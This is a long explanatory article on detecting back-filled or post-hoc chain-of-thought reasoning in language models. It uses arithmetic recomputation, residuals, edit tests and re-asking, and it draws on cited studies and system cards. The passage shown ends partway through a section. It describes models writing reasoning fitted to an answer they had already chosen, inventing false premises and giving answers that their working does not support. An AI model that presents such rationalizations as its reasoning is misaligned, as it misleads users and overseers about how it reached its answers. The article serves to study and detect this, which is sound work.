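# Do a Language Model's Intermediate Numbers Determine Its Answer? Detecting Back-filled Reasoning by Arithmetic Checks

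## What back-filled reasoning is and what the numbers can reveal

Back-filled reasoning, also called post-hoc rationalization, is written reasoning that a language model fits to an answer it has already settled on. It can appear in a chain of thought, the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before or alongside its final answer. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each new piece can depend on everything before it, so the written steps can help produce what follows, though they need not. Readers usually take a chain of thought as an account of how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer.

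A correct answer does not guarantee faithful reasoning. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models, on questions of logic, fact, mathematics and biology. The experts judged 185 of the 790 chains that ended in a correct answer to be unfaithful. Back-filling accounted for about 42 per cent of all unfaithful chains, and in nearly all the others the steps did not properly connect with the question or the answer. The four models are small or old, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems. The experts also had to judge faithfulness from the text, because nobody can directly observe a model's internal reasoning path.

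A model may use intermediate numbers when a question calls for an estimate. It may forecast an election by stating a starting probability and revising it for each new poll, mark an essay by scoring structure and argument separately, or size a market by multiplying a population by a rate. A sub-estimate is a number given in the reasoning as an input to the final answer. The combining rule is the calculation, stated or implied, that turns the sub-estimates into the answer. The forecast uses Bayes' rule (the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence), the essay mark uses a weighted sum, and the market size uses a product. Applying the rule exactly to the stated numbers gives the recomputed answer. The text has arithmetic coherence if the model's own answer agrees with the recomputed answer, within the rounding of the stated numbers.

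### One petrol estimate, three causal orders

Take an invented example. Someone asks a model how much petrol the cars of a certain city burn in a day. The model writes that the city has about 400,000 cars, that each covers 30 km a day, and that a car burns 0.08 litres per km. It then multiplies:

400,000 cars × 30 km × 0.08 litres per km = 960,000 litres

and answers "about 1 million". The multiplication is right and the rounding is reasonable. At least three different histories could lie behind this text:

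- Numbers first (question → numbers → answer): the model settled on the three sub-estimates, and their product gave the answer.
- Answer first (question → answer → numbers): the model settled on a million, and then found sub-estimates that multiply to about that. This is back-filling.
- Common cause (numbers ← question → answer): the question called up a total and, separately, some typical values for cars and distances. Neither determined the other.

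A model sometimes does work out the numbers first and use them to reach its answer. The Alignment Forum post *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* gives the example of converting the hexadecimal number 66666 to decimal. A model may be unable to do this in a single internal pass, but it can work out the conversion in writing, state that the result is 419,430, and refer back to that figure later. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) gave multiple-choice algebra problems to the small model OLMo2-7B. It got 24 per cent right when answering directly and 53 per cent right with written steps, so writing the steps affected its answer on many of the problems.

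The answer-first order needs only a little algebra. Suppose the model starts from 1 million litres, perhaps because the user mentioned that figure, and accepts 400,000 cars and 0.08 litres per km as plausible. The distance must then be 1,000,000 / (400,000 × 0.08) = 31.25 km. That is too precise for a rough estimate, so the model writes 30 km, and the product becomes 960,000 litres, which rounds to 1 million. The resulting text is identical to that of an estimate worked forwards. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to reason in this answer-first order. Each training prompt gave the correct answer and asked for plausible reasoning towards it. The model learned to write the same reasoning text that the researchers used to train their ordinary baseline model, so the same chains served as both derivations and rationalizations.

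The common-cause order sounds stranger because it makes the agreement between numbers and answer a coincidence, but they will roughly agree if the remembered factors and the remembered total are both roughly right. The term comes from *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which inferred causal orders by altering the question and the written steps separately. When GPT-3.5-turbo added six- and nine-digit numbers, corrupting the digits in the steps lowered accuracy only from 78 to 76 per cent, while rewording the instruction lowered it to 53 per cent. On school word problems, putting wrong numbers in the same model's steps lowered accuracy from 74 to 2 per cent. These are old models and the percentages are out of date, but causal order still depends on both the model and the task, so a finding on one kind of question does not carry over to another.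 The paper also separates back-filling from common cause less sharply than the list above does. It describes both as "explaining" rather than reasoning, with a latent belief about the answer shaping the text.

Real cases are often mixtures. In 10 of the 24 pairings of model and task that Bao and colleagues examined, both the question and the written steps influenced the answer. Wan and colleagues put the mixture into a formula. Write Q for the question, R for the reasoning, A for the answer and B for the model's prior belief about the answer. Then

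P(A, R | Q, B) = P(R | Q, B) × P(A | Q, R, B)

The belief B appears in both factors, so it can influence both which reasoning the model writes and how the model uses it. In experiments with Mistral-7B on common-sense questions, strong initial beliefs were associated with shorter reasoning that was more likely to support the initial answer. Similarly, a model inclined towards a million litres might choose 30 km when it would otherwise have chosen 25, and still take its final figure from the product. The numbers would then only partly explain the answer, because the belief influenced the choice of 30.

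Causal order also differs from faithfulness. *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, who argues that the order question → chain of thought → answer is neither necessary nor sufficient for faithfulness. In the petrol estimate, if the model performed exactly this multiplication internally and then wrote it down, the written numbers had no effect on the answer, yet the text describes the process accurately. Conversely, the written 30 km could determine the answer even if the model's stated reason for choosing 30 was false. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, add that reasoning can be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a short text must leave out much of the model's computation. An estimate that never explains where 0.08 came from is incomplete in this sense. Arithmetic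 tests check only whether the stated numbers determined the stated answer, which is a narrower question than faithfulness.

### What a right or wrong product shows

A correct multiplication is compatible with all three causal orders, but it favours those that more often produce coherent text. Suppose, with made-up rates, that numbers-first reasoning is coherent 95 per cent of the time, careful back-filling also 95 per cent, and common cause 40 per cent. Finding coherence then multiplies the odds of numbers first against common cause by 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, but leaves the odds of numbers first against back-filling unchanged. The true rates are unknown and will vary with the model and the task, but a model that is good at arithmetic can make its back-filled numbers fit, so the check is weakest in the cases where detecting back-filling would be most interesting.

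An incorrect multiplication does not prove back-filling either. If the model had written that the product was 1.2 million and answered "about 1.2 million", the most likely explanation would be a slip. *Masked Thought* (2024) uses the category "calculator error", from earlier work on chain of thought, for reasoning that would be entirely correct if an external calculator did the arithmetic. When a model makes such an error, its sub-estimates still produce the answer, but through a faulty multiplication.

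Back-filled reasoning can pass or fail a coherence check. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) altered the internal activations of small models to push them towards the wrong answer on yes-or-no questions, then read what the models wrote. Some chains of thought invented a premise to fit the answer. For example, a model pushed towards calling a sentence about sport plausible wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other chains stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow. In the petrol example, a model already committed to 1.2 million litres could raise the distance to 37.5 km, which makes the product exactly 1.2 million and the text coherent. Or it could leave the distance at 30 km and give 1.2 million anyway. Only the second fails the check, but the first is arguably worse reasoning because it corrupts the distance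 estimate, which someone may want to reuse.

When a model's written steps contain an error but its answer is right, the answer probably didn't come from those steps, because the error should have made it wrong. In Bao and colleagues' addition task, more than 60 per cent of GPT-3.5-turbo's incorrect chains ended in correct sums, as did 74 per cent of GPT-4's. This fits their separate finding that the answer did not depend on the steps in this task. But the inference requires knowing the right answer, which someone asking for an estimate seldom does.

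Coherence within a text is therefore not enough to show what caused the answer. In *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and reports, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise say that attributing an answer to its reasoning requires an intervention. An edit test changes a stated number and checks whether the answer changes as the combining rule requires, which distinguishes the numbers-first order from the other two. A hint test changes an answer suggested in the prompt and checks whether the sub-estimates move to support it, as they should under back-filling. Early answering, which cuts the reasoning short and makes the model answer at once, can show whether the model already had its answer of a million litres before it mentioned any cars.

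### Why numbers make a good test

Most reasoning in prose has no combining rule. Suppose the model had written that the city is sprawling, that its buses are poor and that its residents therefore burn a lot of petrol, perhaps a million litres a day. If "sprawling" is changed to "compact", the answer ought to fall, but the text doesn't determine by how much. If the answer stays at a million, a defender of the model can say that the buses mattered more. The annotators working with Shen and colleagues had to rely on signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanation, which take judgement to recognise.

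The petrol calculation is much less open to dispute. Changing 30 km to 45 km makes the product 1.44 million litres. An answer that stays at "about 1 million" does not reflect the change, and one that rises to 1.2 million reflects only part of it. The rule therefore gives both the direction and the size of the expected change, so we can check the answer without knowing how much petrol the city really burns.

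This advantage lasts only as long as the rule for combining the numbers is clear. If the model lists its three factors and then writes that it has "adjusted for weekend traffic", the factors no longer determine a single answer, and the estimate becomes harder to check, as prose reasoning is.

### When only a summary is visible

All of this assumes that the tester can read the reasoning. Yu and colleagues show what information is lost when the tester cannot, using one run in which a model had to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. The correct answer is 3, and the model answered 27. They compare three views of this run.

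In the full trace, the model gives the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 as 29, when it is 1. It also gets the other three remainders wrong and carries the errors into its later products. A reader can find the first bad step and restart the calculation there. Checking the answer against the trace reveals no contradiction, because the answer of 27 agrees with the faulty working. A summary that mentions modular arithmetic and a remainder of 27 leaves out the individual remainders, so a reader cannot locate the error. (Yu and colleagues wrote this summary as an illustration; no provider issued it.) With the answer alone, a reader cannot check whether it agrees with the working. In all three cases, a reader can still calculate the result from the question and find that 27 is wrong.

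For most estimates, a reader can't fall back on recomputing the answer from the question. The remainder question contains all its inputs, but the petrol question does not give the number of cars in the city. Without the sub-estimates, the reader has nothing from which to recompute "about 1 million".

Users of many leading models can see at most a summary of the model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Users can request a summary written by a different model, but it is off by default on the newest models. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* likewise states that raw reasoning is hidden and a summary is available on request. Summaries can also be empty. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which tested OpenAI models on human-rights cases, reports empty summaries in 50, 20 and 7 per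 cent of cases under three prompt settings, although the models had used thousands of tokens (the small units of text in which providers bill) on reasoning.

An arithmetic check on a summary tests the summary, not the original reasoning. If the summarising model rounds 0.08 litres to 0.1, the visible numbers multiply to 1.2 million and seem to contradict an answer of "about 1 million", though the original calculation was sound. A summary can also make inconsistent reasoning look consistent. Asking the model to show its working in the reply does not fully solve the problem, because hidden reasoning may have already fixed the answer. The visible working could then be an honest copy of the hidden calculation or a new rationalization, and readers cannot tell which from the reply alone. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, are easier to examine. OpenAI's *How to handle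 the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how services that run its open-weight gpt-oss models can return the raw reasoning, which OpenAI's own hosted models do not offer.

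## Recompute the answer from the stated numbers and explain any mismatch

When a model's working is visible, the simplest check is to redo the calculation. It needs only the text and a calculator.

1. List each sub-estimate with its unit. The petrol example has 400,000 cars, 30 km per car per day and 0.08 litres per km. If the model revised a number along the way, take the last value before the answer.
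2. Write down the combining rule and confirm that the units work out. Cars × km per car per day × litres per km gives litres per day, which is what the question asked for.
3. Apply the rule to the stated numbers, keeping every digit.
4. Compare the result with the model's answer, allowing for rounding.

Steps 1 and 2 need the most care. A model may write "8 litres per 100 km" in one line and use 0.08 in the next, or it may give fuel economy in km per litre, which means dividing by the figure instead of multiplying. If the text supports two readings of the rule, the tester should compute and report both. The tester should not keep trying rules until one matches, because four numbers and a free choice of operations can produce a result near almost any target, and the match would then be the tester's own back-filling. If a second language model extracts the numbers, each one should be checked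 against the text, since that model may correct a figure that looks wrong without marking the change.

### Residuals and rounding

For a product, the residual measures the gap between the two answers:

residual = log10(stated answer / recomputed answer)

A residual of 0 means exact agreement, +1 means the stated answer is ten times too large, and −1 means it is ten times too small. The logarithm puts doubling and halving equally far from zero, at +0.301 and −0.301. In the petrol example the recomputed answer is 960,000 litres, so a stated answer of "1 million" has a residual of 0.018 and "2 million" has one of 0.319.

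How large a residual can rounding explain? A model that writes "400,000 cars" probably means a figure somewhere between 350,000 and 450,000. Likewise 30 km covers 25 to 35, and 0.08 litres covers 0.075 to 0.085. Multiplying the low ends together, and then the high ends, gives the range of answers that the stated numbers can support:

350,000 × 25 × 0.075 = 656,250
450,000 × 35 × 0.085 = 1,338,750

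An answer of 1 million lies inside this range and passes. An answer of 2 million fails even if the model rounded it, because the smallest number that rounds to 2 million is 1.5 million, which is still above the range's upper limit of 1.34 million. The corresponding tolerance for the residual is −0.165 to +0.144. Numbers that are exact by definition, such as seven days in a week, have no rounding range.

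This tolerance is generous, because the product reaches the bottom of the range only if all three true values lie at the bottom of theirs. If the rounding errors were independent and evenly spread, the product would typically be off by about 13 per cent and would seldom fall outside 720,000 to 1.2 million. But independence is in doubt, since a model that fits numbers to an answer can round every factor in the direction that helps. The range also widens with each factor. A "3" covers 2.5 to 3.5, a ratio of 1.4 between top and bottom. Ten such factors give a ratio of 29, so an estimate with that many roughly rounded factors can hardly fail the check.

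The check should be stricter when the model has written out the product. If it wrote 960,000, the rounding of the factors no longer matters, and an answer of 1.3 million needs an explanation even though it lies inside the range.

### Weighted sums and Bayes' rule

Suppose a model marks an essay out of 10. It gives structure a 6 and argument an 8, with weights of 40 and 60 per cent. The recomputed mark is

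0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2

For a sum, the natural measure of the gap is the stated value minus the recomputed one. If the recomputed mark is 7.2, a stated mark of 7 is 0.2 too low, which is ordinary rounding, while a 9 is 1.8 too high. If the 6 and the 8 are themselves rounded, the recomputed mark could be anything from 6.7 to 7.7. But many marking schemes allow only whole scores, in which case only the final mark is rounded. The weights should also add up to 100 per cent. If they come to 90, the model has either left out a criterion or rescaled the rest without showing it.

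Bayes' rule is easiest to check in odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40 per cent chance of winning, then judges a new poll result to be three times as likely if the candidate will win as if the candidate will lose. The starting odds are 0.4 / 0.6, or 0.667, and tripling them gives odds of 2, which is a probability of 67 per cent. If the model rounded the starting probability to the nearest 5 points and the ratio to the nearest whole number, the result can lie between 60 and 72 per cent, so a forecast of 70 per cent passes the check but one of 75 per cent does not.

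The residual for a forecast should compare odds too, because percentage points understate changes near the ends of the scale. Going from 98 to 99 per cent roughly doubles the odds. When a model updates on several polls in turn, multiplying the likelihood ratios assumes that the polls are independent once the outcome is fixed, which two polls of the same panel are not. A model that updates less than the rule requires may have allowed for this dependence, so the tester should look for a sentence explaining the adjustment before recording an error.

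### When the model leaves a factor out

If one number is missing, a reader can solve for it. Suppose the model works out 960,000 litres, writes that it has "adjusted for weekend traffic" and answers 1.2 million. The implied adjustment factor is 1,200,000 / 960,000 = 1.25. If the model has also written that people drive less at weekends, the adjustment should have lowered the estimate.

The same method works for the other rules. An essay mark of 7.5 from scores of 6 and 8 implies a weight of 75 per cent on argument, the higher score. No weighting of those two scores can produce a mark of 9. In forecasts, a model often gives the probability of the evidence if its hypothesis is true but omits the probability if it is false. For example, a model might raise a candidate's chance of winning from 40 to 75 per cent after a poll result that it considers 60 per cent likely if the candidate is going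 to win. This multiplies the odds by 4.5, which implies that the same result is about 13 per cent likely (60 / 4.5) if the candidate is going to lose. A reader can then judge whether 13 per cent is reasonable.

A product with a missing factor can never fail the arithmetic check, because some value of that factor always gives the stated answer. It should be recorded as "undetermined", along with the implied value. Asking the model for the missing number afterwards doesn't help much, since it can choose one that fits.

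### What recomputation showed about published statistics

Scientists have used this kind of check on each other's papers for about a decade. In 2016 Nick Brown and James Heathers described the GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means). If 20 people each give a whole-number rating, their mean must be a multiple of 0.05, so it can be 3.45 or 3.50 but not 3.47. Of the 71 recent psychology articles they could test this way, about half reported at least one impossible mean. In the same year Michèle Nuijten and colleagues ran a program called statcheck on papers from eight psychology journals. The program recomputes each p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect) from the other statistics in the same sentence. About half the papers had at least one p-value that did not match, and in about one paper in eight, a mismatch might have changed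 the conclusion.

Neither tool can detect intent. A typing mistake, a participant who skipped a question, an unusual rounding habit and invented data can all produce an impossible mean. Brown and Heathers obtained the data for nine of the articles flagged by GRIM and confirmed a reporting error in every one, but these errors do not establish fraud. Nuijten and colleagues found serious mismatches more often among results reported as significant. This fits a bias towards the conclusion researchers wanted, but it would also fit researchers double-checking only their disappointing results. A person who invents a data set and calculates its mean correctly will pass both tests.

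A residual is the difference between the language model's stated answer and the answer recomputed from its stated numbers. One large residual shows only that there is a fault somewhere between the numbers and the answer. If many residuals lean towards a figure that users had suggested, something is probably pulling the answers that way.

### Four causes of a mismatch

The table gives an invented example of each common cause, all from the petrol estimate, where the correct product is 960,000 litres.

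| Cause | What the model does | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation slip | Writes 400,000 × 30 = 1.2 million, then answers 96,000 | One wrong step, and everything after it follows |
| Copying error | Works out 12 million km and 960,000 litres, then answers 12 million | The answer appears earlier in the text as something else |
| Unstated adjustment | Works out 960,000, then answers 1.2 million | A modest, round ratio, perhaps with a phrase such as "to be safe" |
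| Answer taken from elsewhere | Works out 960,000, then answers 2 million | The number appears in the prompt, or before any working, or nowhere else |

The size of the residual often narrows down the possible causes of a mismatch. A model that leaves out the multiplication by distance would answer 32,000, giving a residual of −1.48, the negative logarithm of 30. Confusing a day with a year gives ±2.56, and labelling an answer in US gallons as litres gives −0.58. A residual close to one of these values suggests a slip or a unit error, though comparing it with a longer list of values makes a coincidental match more likely.

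Experiments on small networks suggest what an ordinary slip looks like. *Shattered Compositionality* (Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on arithmetic. When adding four numbers, the networks learned the leading digit first and the units digit last. When multiplying a long number by a single digit, they learned from both ends, so the middle digits came late. A half-trained network would therefore tend to get the size of a product about right but some of its middle digits wrong. If larger models slip in the same way, a slip should leave a residual close to zero unless it involves a power of ten, and a residual of 0.3 would need another explanation. The networks had only about 10 million parameters, and the order in which a network learns digits is indirect evidence about the mistakes a finished model makes.

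Giving the model a calculator helps separate the causes. Slips should disappear, while copying errors, adjustments and borrowed answers remain. In the edit experiments of the next section, a calculation tool removes most mismatches. If you suspect a copying error, you can search the working for the answer, paying most attention to the last number before it, because models sometimes repeat that number. To check for a borrowed answer, you can search the prompt, then ask the bare question in a new conversation and request a number with no working. If the model immediately replies "2 million", it could produce that figure without working through cars and distances.

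### Asking again from the finished reasoning

Another test is to show the model its own finished reasoning and ask for the answer again. *TrAC* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates this. It keeps the question and the reasoning, removes the original answer, and adds a marker that closes the reasoning, followed by the words "The final answer is". The model completes the sentence in at most 16 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. The test requires no answer key and no second full solution.

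Yu, Jiang and colleagues illustrate their method with a made-up example, the equation 3(x − 2) = 24. The model divides by 3 to get x − 2 = 8, adds 2 to get x = 10, and then returns 8. When asked again from the same reasoning, it gives 10. The reasoning supports the right answer, but the model first copied an intermediate value instead. In their tests on five sets of mathematics problems with six open-weight models, the second answer matched the first for 87.6 per cent of the correct responses but only 24.7 per cent of the incorrect ones.

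They also scored each response by how likely it was to be right, and measured how often a correct response outranked an incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.50. Checking only whether the two answers matched gave 0.751, and adding the model's confidence in its second answer raised this to 0.834. A score that also used the model's token-by-token uncertainty during the original reasoning reached 0.894, slightly better than a vote among eight separately written solutions (0.878). The second question added about 2 per cent to the running time. In 243 cases, all eight solutions agreed on a wrong answer. Voting can't distinguish these from unanimous correct answers, but scores based on the second question still tended to rank them lower.

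For an estimate, the model's second answer helps explain the mismatch. Suppose the model worked out 960,000 litres but answered 2 million. If it now gives 960,000, its reasoning supports that figure, and the first answer was probably a copying error or chance variation. If it gives 2 million again, a copying error is less likely. It may be repeating the same mistake, applying an adjustment it never wrote down, or using a figure from outside its working.

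A matching second answer is weak evidence that the reasoning produced the first. In one test by Yu, Jiang and colleagues, the model Qwen3-8B got 31 per cent of a set of technical problems right, yet its two answers matched 67 per cent of the time. Even if every correct answer was among the matches, the model must have repeated more than half of its wrong answers. A model can also reproduce its answer from the question alone. When the researchers left out the reasoning, their score was still 0.734, compared with 0.834 with it. A tester should therefore run the same control by asking for the answer from the question alone. If that also gives 2 million, the figure probably didn't come from the factors.

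If the reasoning ends with "so about 2 million", the model can answer by repeating that phrase, so the tester should cut the text just before it. The method also requires access to the full reasoning and the ability to make the model continue from it, which open-weight models allow. Pasting visible working into a new chat with a closed model is a different test, because the model then receives the working as user input.

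### When no calculation leads to the answer

Sometimes the working contains nothing to recompute. In the largest audit of such cases, *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models a string of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated and separated by commas, and asked how many there were. Accuracy stayed high up to some length and then collapsed, at 50 items for the median model and 627 for the best. Letting models reason first did not change the median.

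To find out why, Dai and Fan retrieved stored reasoning from 117 model set-ups and read all 697 traces that ended in a wrong result. In 434 of them, or 62 per cent, the returned number could not be derived from the visible reasoning. They also sorted the 697 failures by type:

| Failure | Traces |
|---|---|
| A number appears before any counting, and every check then agrees with it | 57 |
| The model describes a method but does no work | 47 |
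| The model counts a faulty copy of the string | 26 |
| The model's own list runs on past the true end | 96 |
| The model's own list stops at a round number | 125 |
| A real count mis-sizes the last group | 95 |
| A valid formula uses a value that the model never measured | 56 |
| The model rechecks until it runs out of its token allowance | 140 |
| The result never reaches the reply | 55 |

The 57 traces in the top row, or 8 per cent, come closest to back-filling here. In some of them, the model "confirmed" its first number by several supposedly separate methods that all gave the same result. Adding the traces that describe a method without applying it brings the total to 104, so at least 330 of the 434 underivable answers failed in some other way. Answers without a derivation are therefore much more common than answers the model visibly tried to justify.

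The 56 traces with an unmeasured value show the opposite problem. The number of items is the number of commas plus one, so a model that writes "99 commas, therefore 100 items" has added correctly. But if it never counted the commas, the 99 is a guess, and the estimate of 100 is worthless even though the recomputed answer matches.

Some correct answers also lacked derivations. Dai and Fan examined 80 correct answers to strings longer than the model could reliably count, and 30 of them included no actual count. One model stopped counting at 93 and wrote that it would settle on 198, which was correct. Longer reasoning didn't guarantee a correct answer either. Among the longer strings, the median correct trace used about 2,100 tokens of reasoning and the median wrong one about 2,700.

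One of their side experiments offers a way to find where an error arose. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash gave an answer exactly 100 too low in 32 of its 47 errors beyond the length it could count. Such a mistake could occur while the model writes out a three-digit number, so Dai and Fan asked for the answer in words, and then as digits separated by spaces. The answer was still exactly 100 too low in 31 of 62 errors with words and 42 of 58 with spaced digits. Since the mistake persisted in both formats, it probably arose before the model wrote the final answer, perhaps in the reasoning text. The same check works on an estimate: a reader can ask for the total in words or in different units and see whether the residual stays the same.

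We can't assume the 62 per cent figure holds for estimates like the petrol one. Some of the traces were only providers' summaries. Counting identical items is also unusually hard to do with written reasoning, because a note such as "50 so far" can't be tied to a place in the string. The same models did far better when each step had its own label. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 lost count at 89 identical items but kept a running total through as many as 320 listed additions and subtractions. The factors in an estimate have names, so a model can at least refer back to them.

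### Deriving 24 and writing 48

In the counting traces, we usually don't know where an answer came from if it can't be derived from the stated numbers. Anthropic traced the source in one such case, described in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report released with the model. During training, the model was solving for the area of a triangle, S. It reached −½S = −12 and correctly concluded that S = 24, but then wrote that the answer was 48. It corrected itself and wrote 48 again many times, and it also wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident". The final reply derived 24 in one line and gave 48 in the next. Anthropic calls this answer thrashing.

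The model had recalled the answer 48 from memory before it wrote any working, but arithmetic alone would have suggested the wrong cause. The residual is log10(48 / 24), or 0.301, which is what mishandling the factor of one half would produce, yet the model got that step right repeatedly. Anthropic found that the training data contained an incorrect answer for this problem, so training had rewarded the model for replying 48. The researchers then traced the "48" back through the model's internal activity to a feature (a recurring pattern of activity) that promotes writing 48 and was already active while the model was reading the problem. A second tool, which turns internal activity into text, described the same stage as recognition of a classic problem whose "standard answer is 48".

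This is about the most direct evidence possible for a borrowed answer, but it comes from a single transcript, and the borrowing was visible in the model's working. A model that had memorised 48 and then wrote −½S = −24 would have produced coherent working with no sign of struggle.

Answer thrashing is rare. In the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports it in around 0.01 per cent of training transcripts, and at a rate about 70 per cent lower than in Opus 4.6. If the first figure refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 would have been roughly 0.03 per cent. (The Opus card's figure of 0.5 per cent is the share of training episodes in which a feature for panic was active, with or without thrashing.) Mythos Preview sometimes thrashed over variable names in code, where no wrong answer label was involved, so Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to memorised sequences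 in general. In most cases the model recovered and gave the right output. Anthropic does not expect to see thrashing at any noticeable rate in ordinary use.

### When the prompt asks for the answer first

Many prompts and forms ask for the answer first and the reasons after it. A model writes from left to right, so factors written after the answer cannot have helped to produce it.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models to Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that nobody can look up. In their main prompts, they asked the models to reason step by step, or to break the quantity into factors and multiply them, but required the final number first, then a confidence score, then a short rationale. Hidden reasoning was off, so a model that followed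 the format wrote its answer before any factors. It could still have combined some factors internally, but the written ones could not have contributed to the answer. On the main set of questions, the models came within a factor of about three of the truth only 12 to 34 per cent of the time, so most of these rationales accompanied a wrong number.

In the opposite arrangement, the models listed their factors first and a calculator multiplied them. This eliminated multiplication errors, but the answers got much worse. The average error of teams of three rose by 0.54 orders of magnitude, or roughly a factor of 3.5, and the share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5 to 66.9 per cent. Fortuna and Bertalanič conclude that the choice of factors caused the problem, since multiplying several bad factors can produce a larger error than making one bad guess.

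That result suggests that a mismatch may be acceptable to someone who only wants a good estimate. When a model works out an absurd product and then gives a more sensible answer, it may be more accurate for not using the numbers it stated. The answer may be worth using even though the factors are not, since they neither produced the answer nor agree with it. The comparison is imperfect because the calculator prompt also changed other instructions, and the models were small and had no extended reasoning.

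The argument from order holds only if hidden reasoning is off, as it was here, or if the tester can read it.

Answer-first prompts can also supply a baseline for the arithmetic check. With hidden reasoning off, a tester asks a model the same questions twice, once with the factors first and once with the answer first, and counts how many replies in each set are coherent, meaning that the answer falls within the rounding range. If 95 per cent of the factors-first replies are coherent but only 40 per cent of the answer-first ones are, the model is poor at fitting factors to an answer it has already written, so a coherent reply is fair evidence that it calculated the answer from the factors. If the answer-first figure is 90 per cent, the model can fit factors to an answer almost as easily as it can multiply them, and coherence is very weak evidence. The baseline may still understate how well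 a model can back-fill, because a model that settles on an unstated answer before writing its factors can adjust both as it writes.

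## Edit a stated number where a fixed rule gives the answer

A tester can recompute an answer to see whether it agrees with the stated numbers, then edit one of those numbers to see whether the answer depends on it. In the petrol estimate, the tester keeps the question the same, changes the stated distance from 30 km to 60 km and lets the model finish the reply. If the model uses the edited distance, its answer should rise from 960,000 to 1.92 million litres.

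The edit test has five steps.

1. Start from a reply whose answer agrees with its numbers. Otherwise a mismatch after the edit may have been there before it.
2. Replace one sub-estimate with a different but believable value.
3. Delete whatever the model calculated from the old value, including the final answer.
4. Make the model continue from the edited text, several times.
5. Make it continue the unedited text equally often. The spread of these answers shows how much the total varies by chance.

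Step 3 is easy to neglect, but if "12 million km a day" stays in the text, the model can multiply that by 0.08 and reach the old total without using the edited distance. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes experiments that deleted or altered one reasoning step and left the rest in place. In the vast majority of cases the change had no meaningful effect, probably because the model could recover the right answer from other steps. An unchanged estimate is therefore weak evidence of back-filling if the old value remains elsewhere in another form.

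### Responsiveness

For a product, one ratio summarises the result:

responsiveness = log(new answer / old answer) / log(new factor / old factor)

Changing 30 km to 60 km doubles the factor. If the answer also doubles, from 960,000 to 1.92 million litres, the responsiveness is 1. It is 0 if the answer stays the same, and 0.54 if the answer rises to 1.4 million litres. A number that the model divides by, such as fuel economy in km per litre, should have a responsiveness of −1.

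Values between 0 and 1 have a simple meaning if the model blends the product with a total it already favours. Suppose that

log(answer) = w × log(product) + (1 − w) × log(favoured total)

where w is the weight on the product. Doubling one factor adds log 2 to log(product) and leaves the favoured total alone, so log(answer) rises by w × log 2. The responsiveness is then exactly w. With a favoured total of 960,000 litres and equal weights, the model would answer about 1.36 million after the edit. But an average of 0.5 over many runs can also arise when half the runs follow the edit fully and half ignore it, so it is worth looking at the individual answers before averaging them.

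The edit has to be large enough to change the rounded answer. Changing 30 km to 33 km makes the product 1.056 million litres, which still rounds to "about 1 million", so a model that calculated correctly would score 0. Doubling a number is usually enough, though rounding can still shift the score slightly. An answer that goes from "1 million" to "1.9 million" scores 0.93 instead of 1.

For other rules, the tester can divide the actual change in the answer by the change the rule requires. In the essay marked 7.2, raising the structure score from 6 to 9 at a weight of 40 per cent should add 1.2 marks, so a rise of 0.6 is a responsiveness of 0.5. With Bayes' rule, the tester should measure both changes in the logarithm of the odds. Doubling the likelihood ratio of the poll from 3 to 6 should raise the candidate's chance from 67 to 80 per cent, so a rise to only 74 per cent is a responsiveness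 of about 0.5.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar ratio in *EDIT* to study models that mark school biology answers. They change the mark scheme instead of a sub-estimate, have the model mark the same answer again, and divide the change in its mark by the change that the new scheme requires. For Qwen3-8B without extra training, moving the marks for whole levels of quality gave ratios of 1.00, 1.13 and 1.14. Multiplying the value of every point by 0.5, 1.5 and 2 gave 1.47, 0.16 and 0.11. The six ratios average 0.84, which is close to 1 only because the overreactions offset the two cases where the model mostly ignored the change. Wu and colleagues therefore report the average distance from 1, which is 0.41.

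They also separate marks of zero, because a zero stays zero however much each point is worth. After they doubled the points, 27.5 per cent of this model's marks were zero. Forecasts have the same problem at exactly 0 and 100 per cent, because no likelihood ratio can move those probabilities.

### Twelve models and four kinds of working

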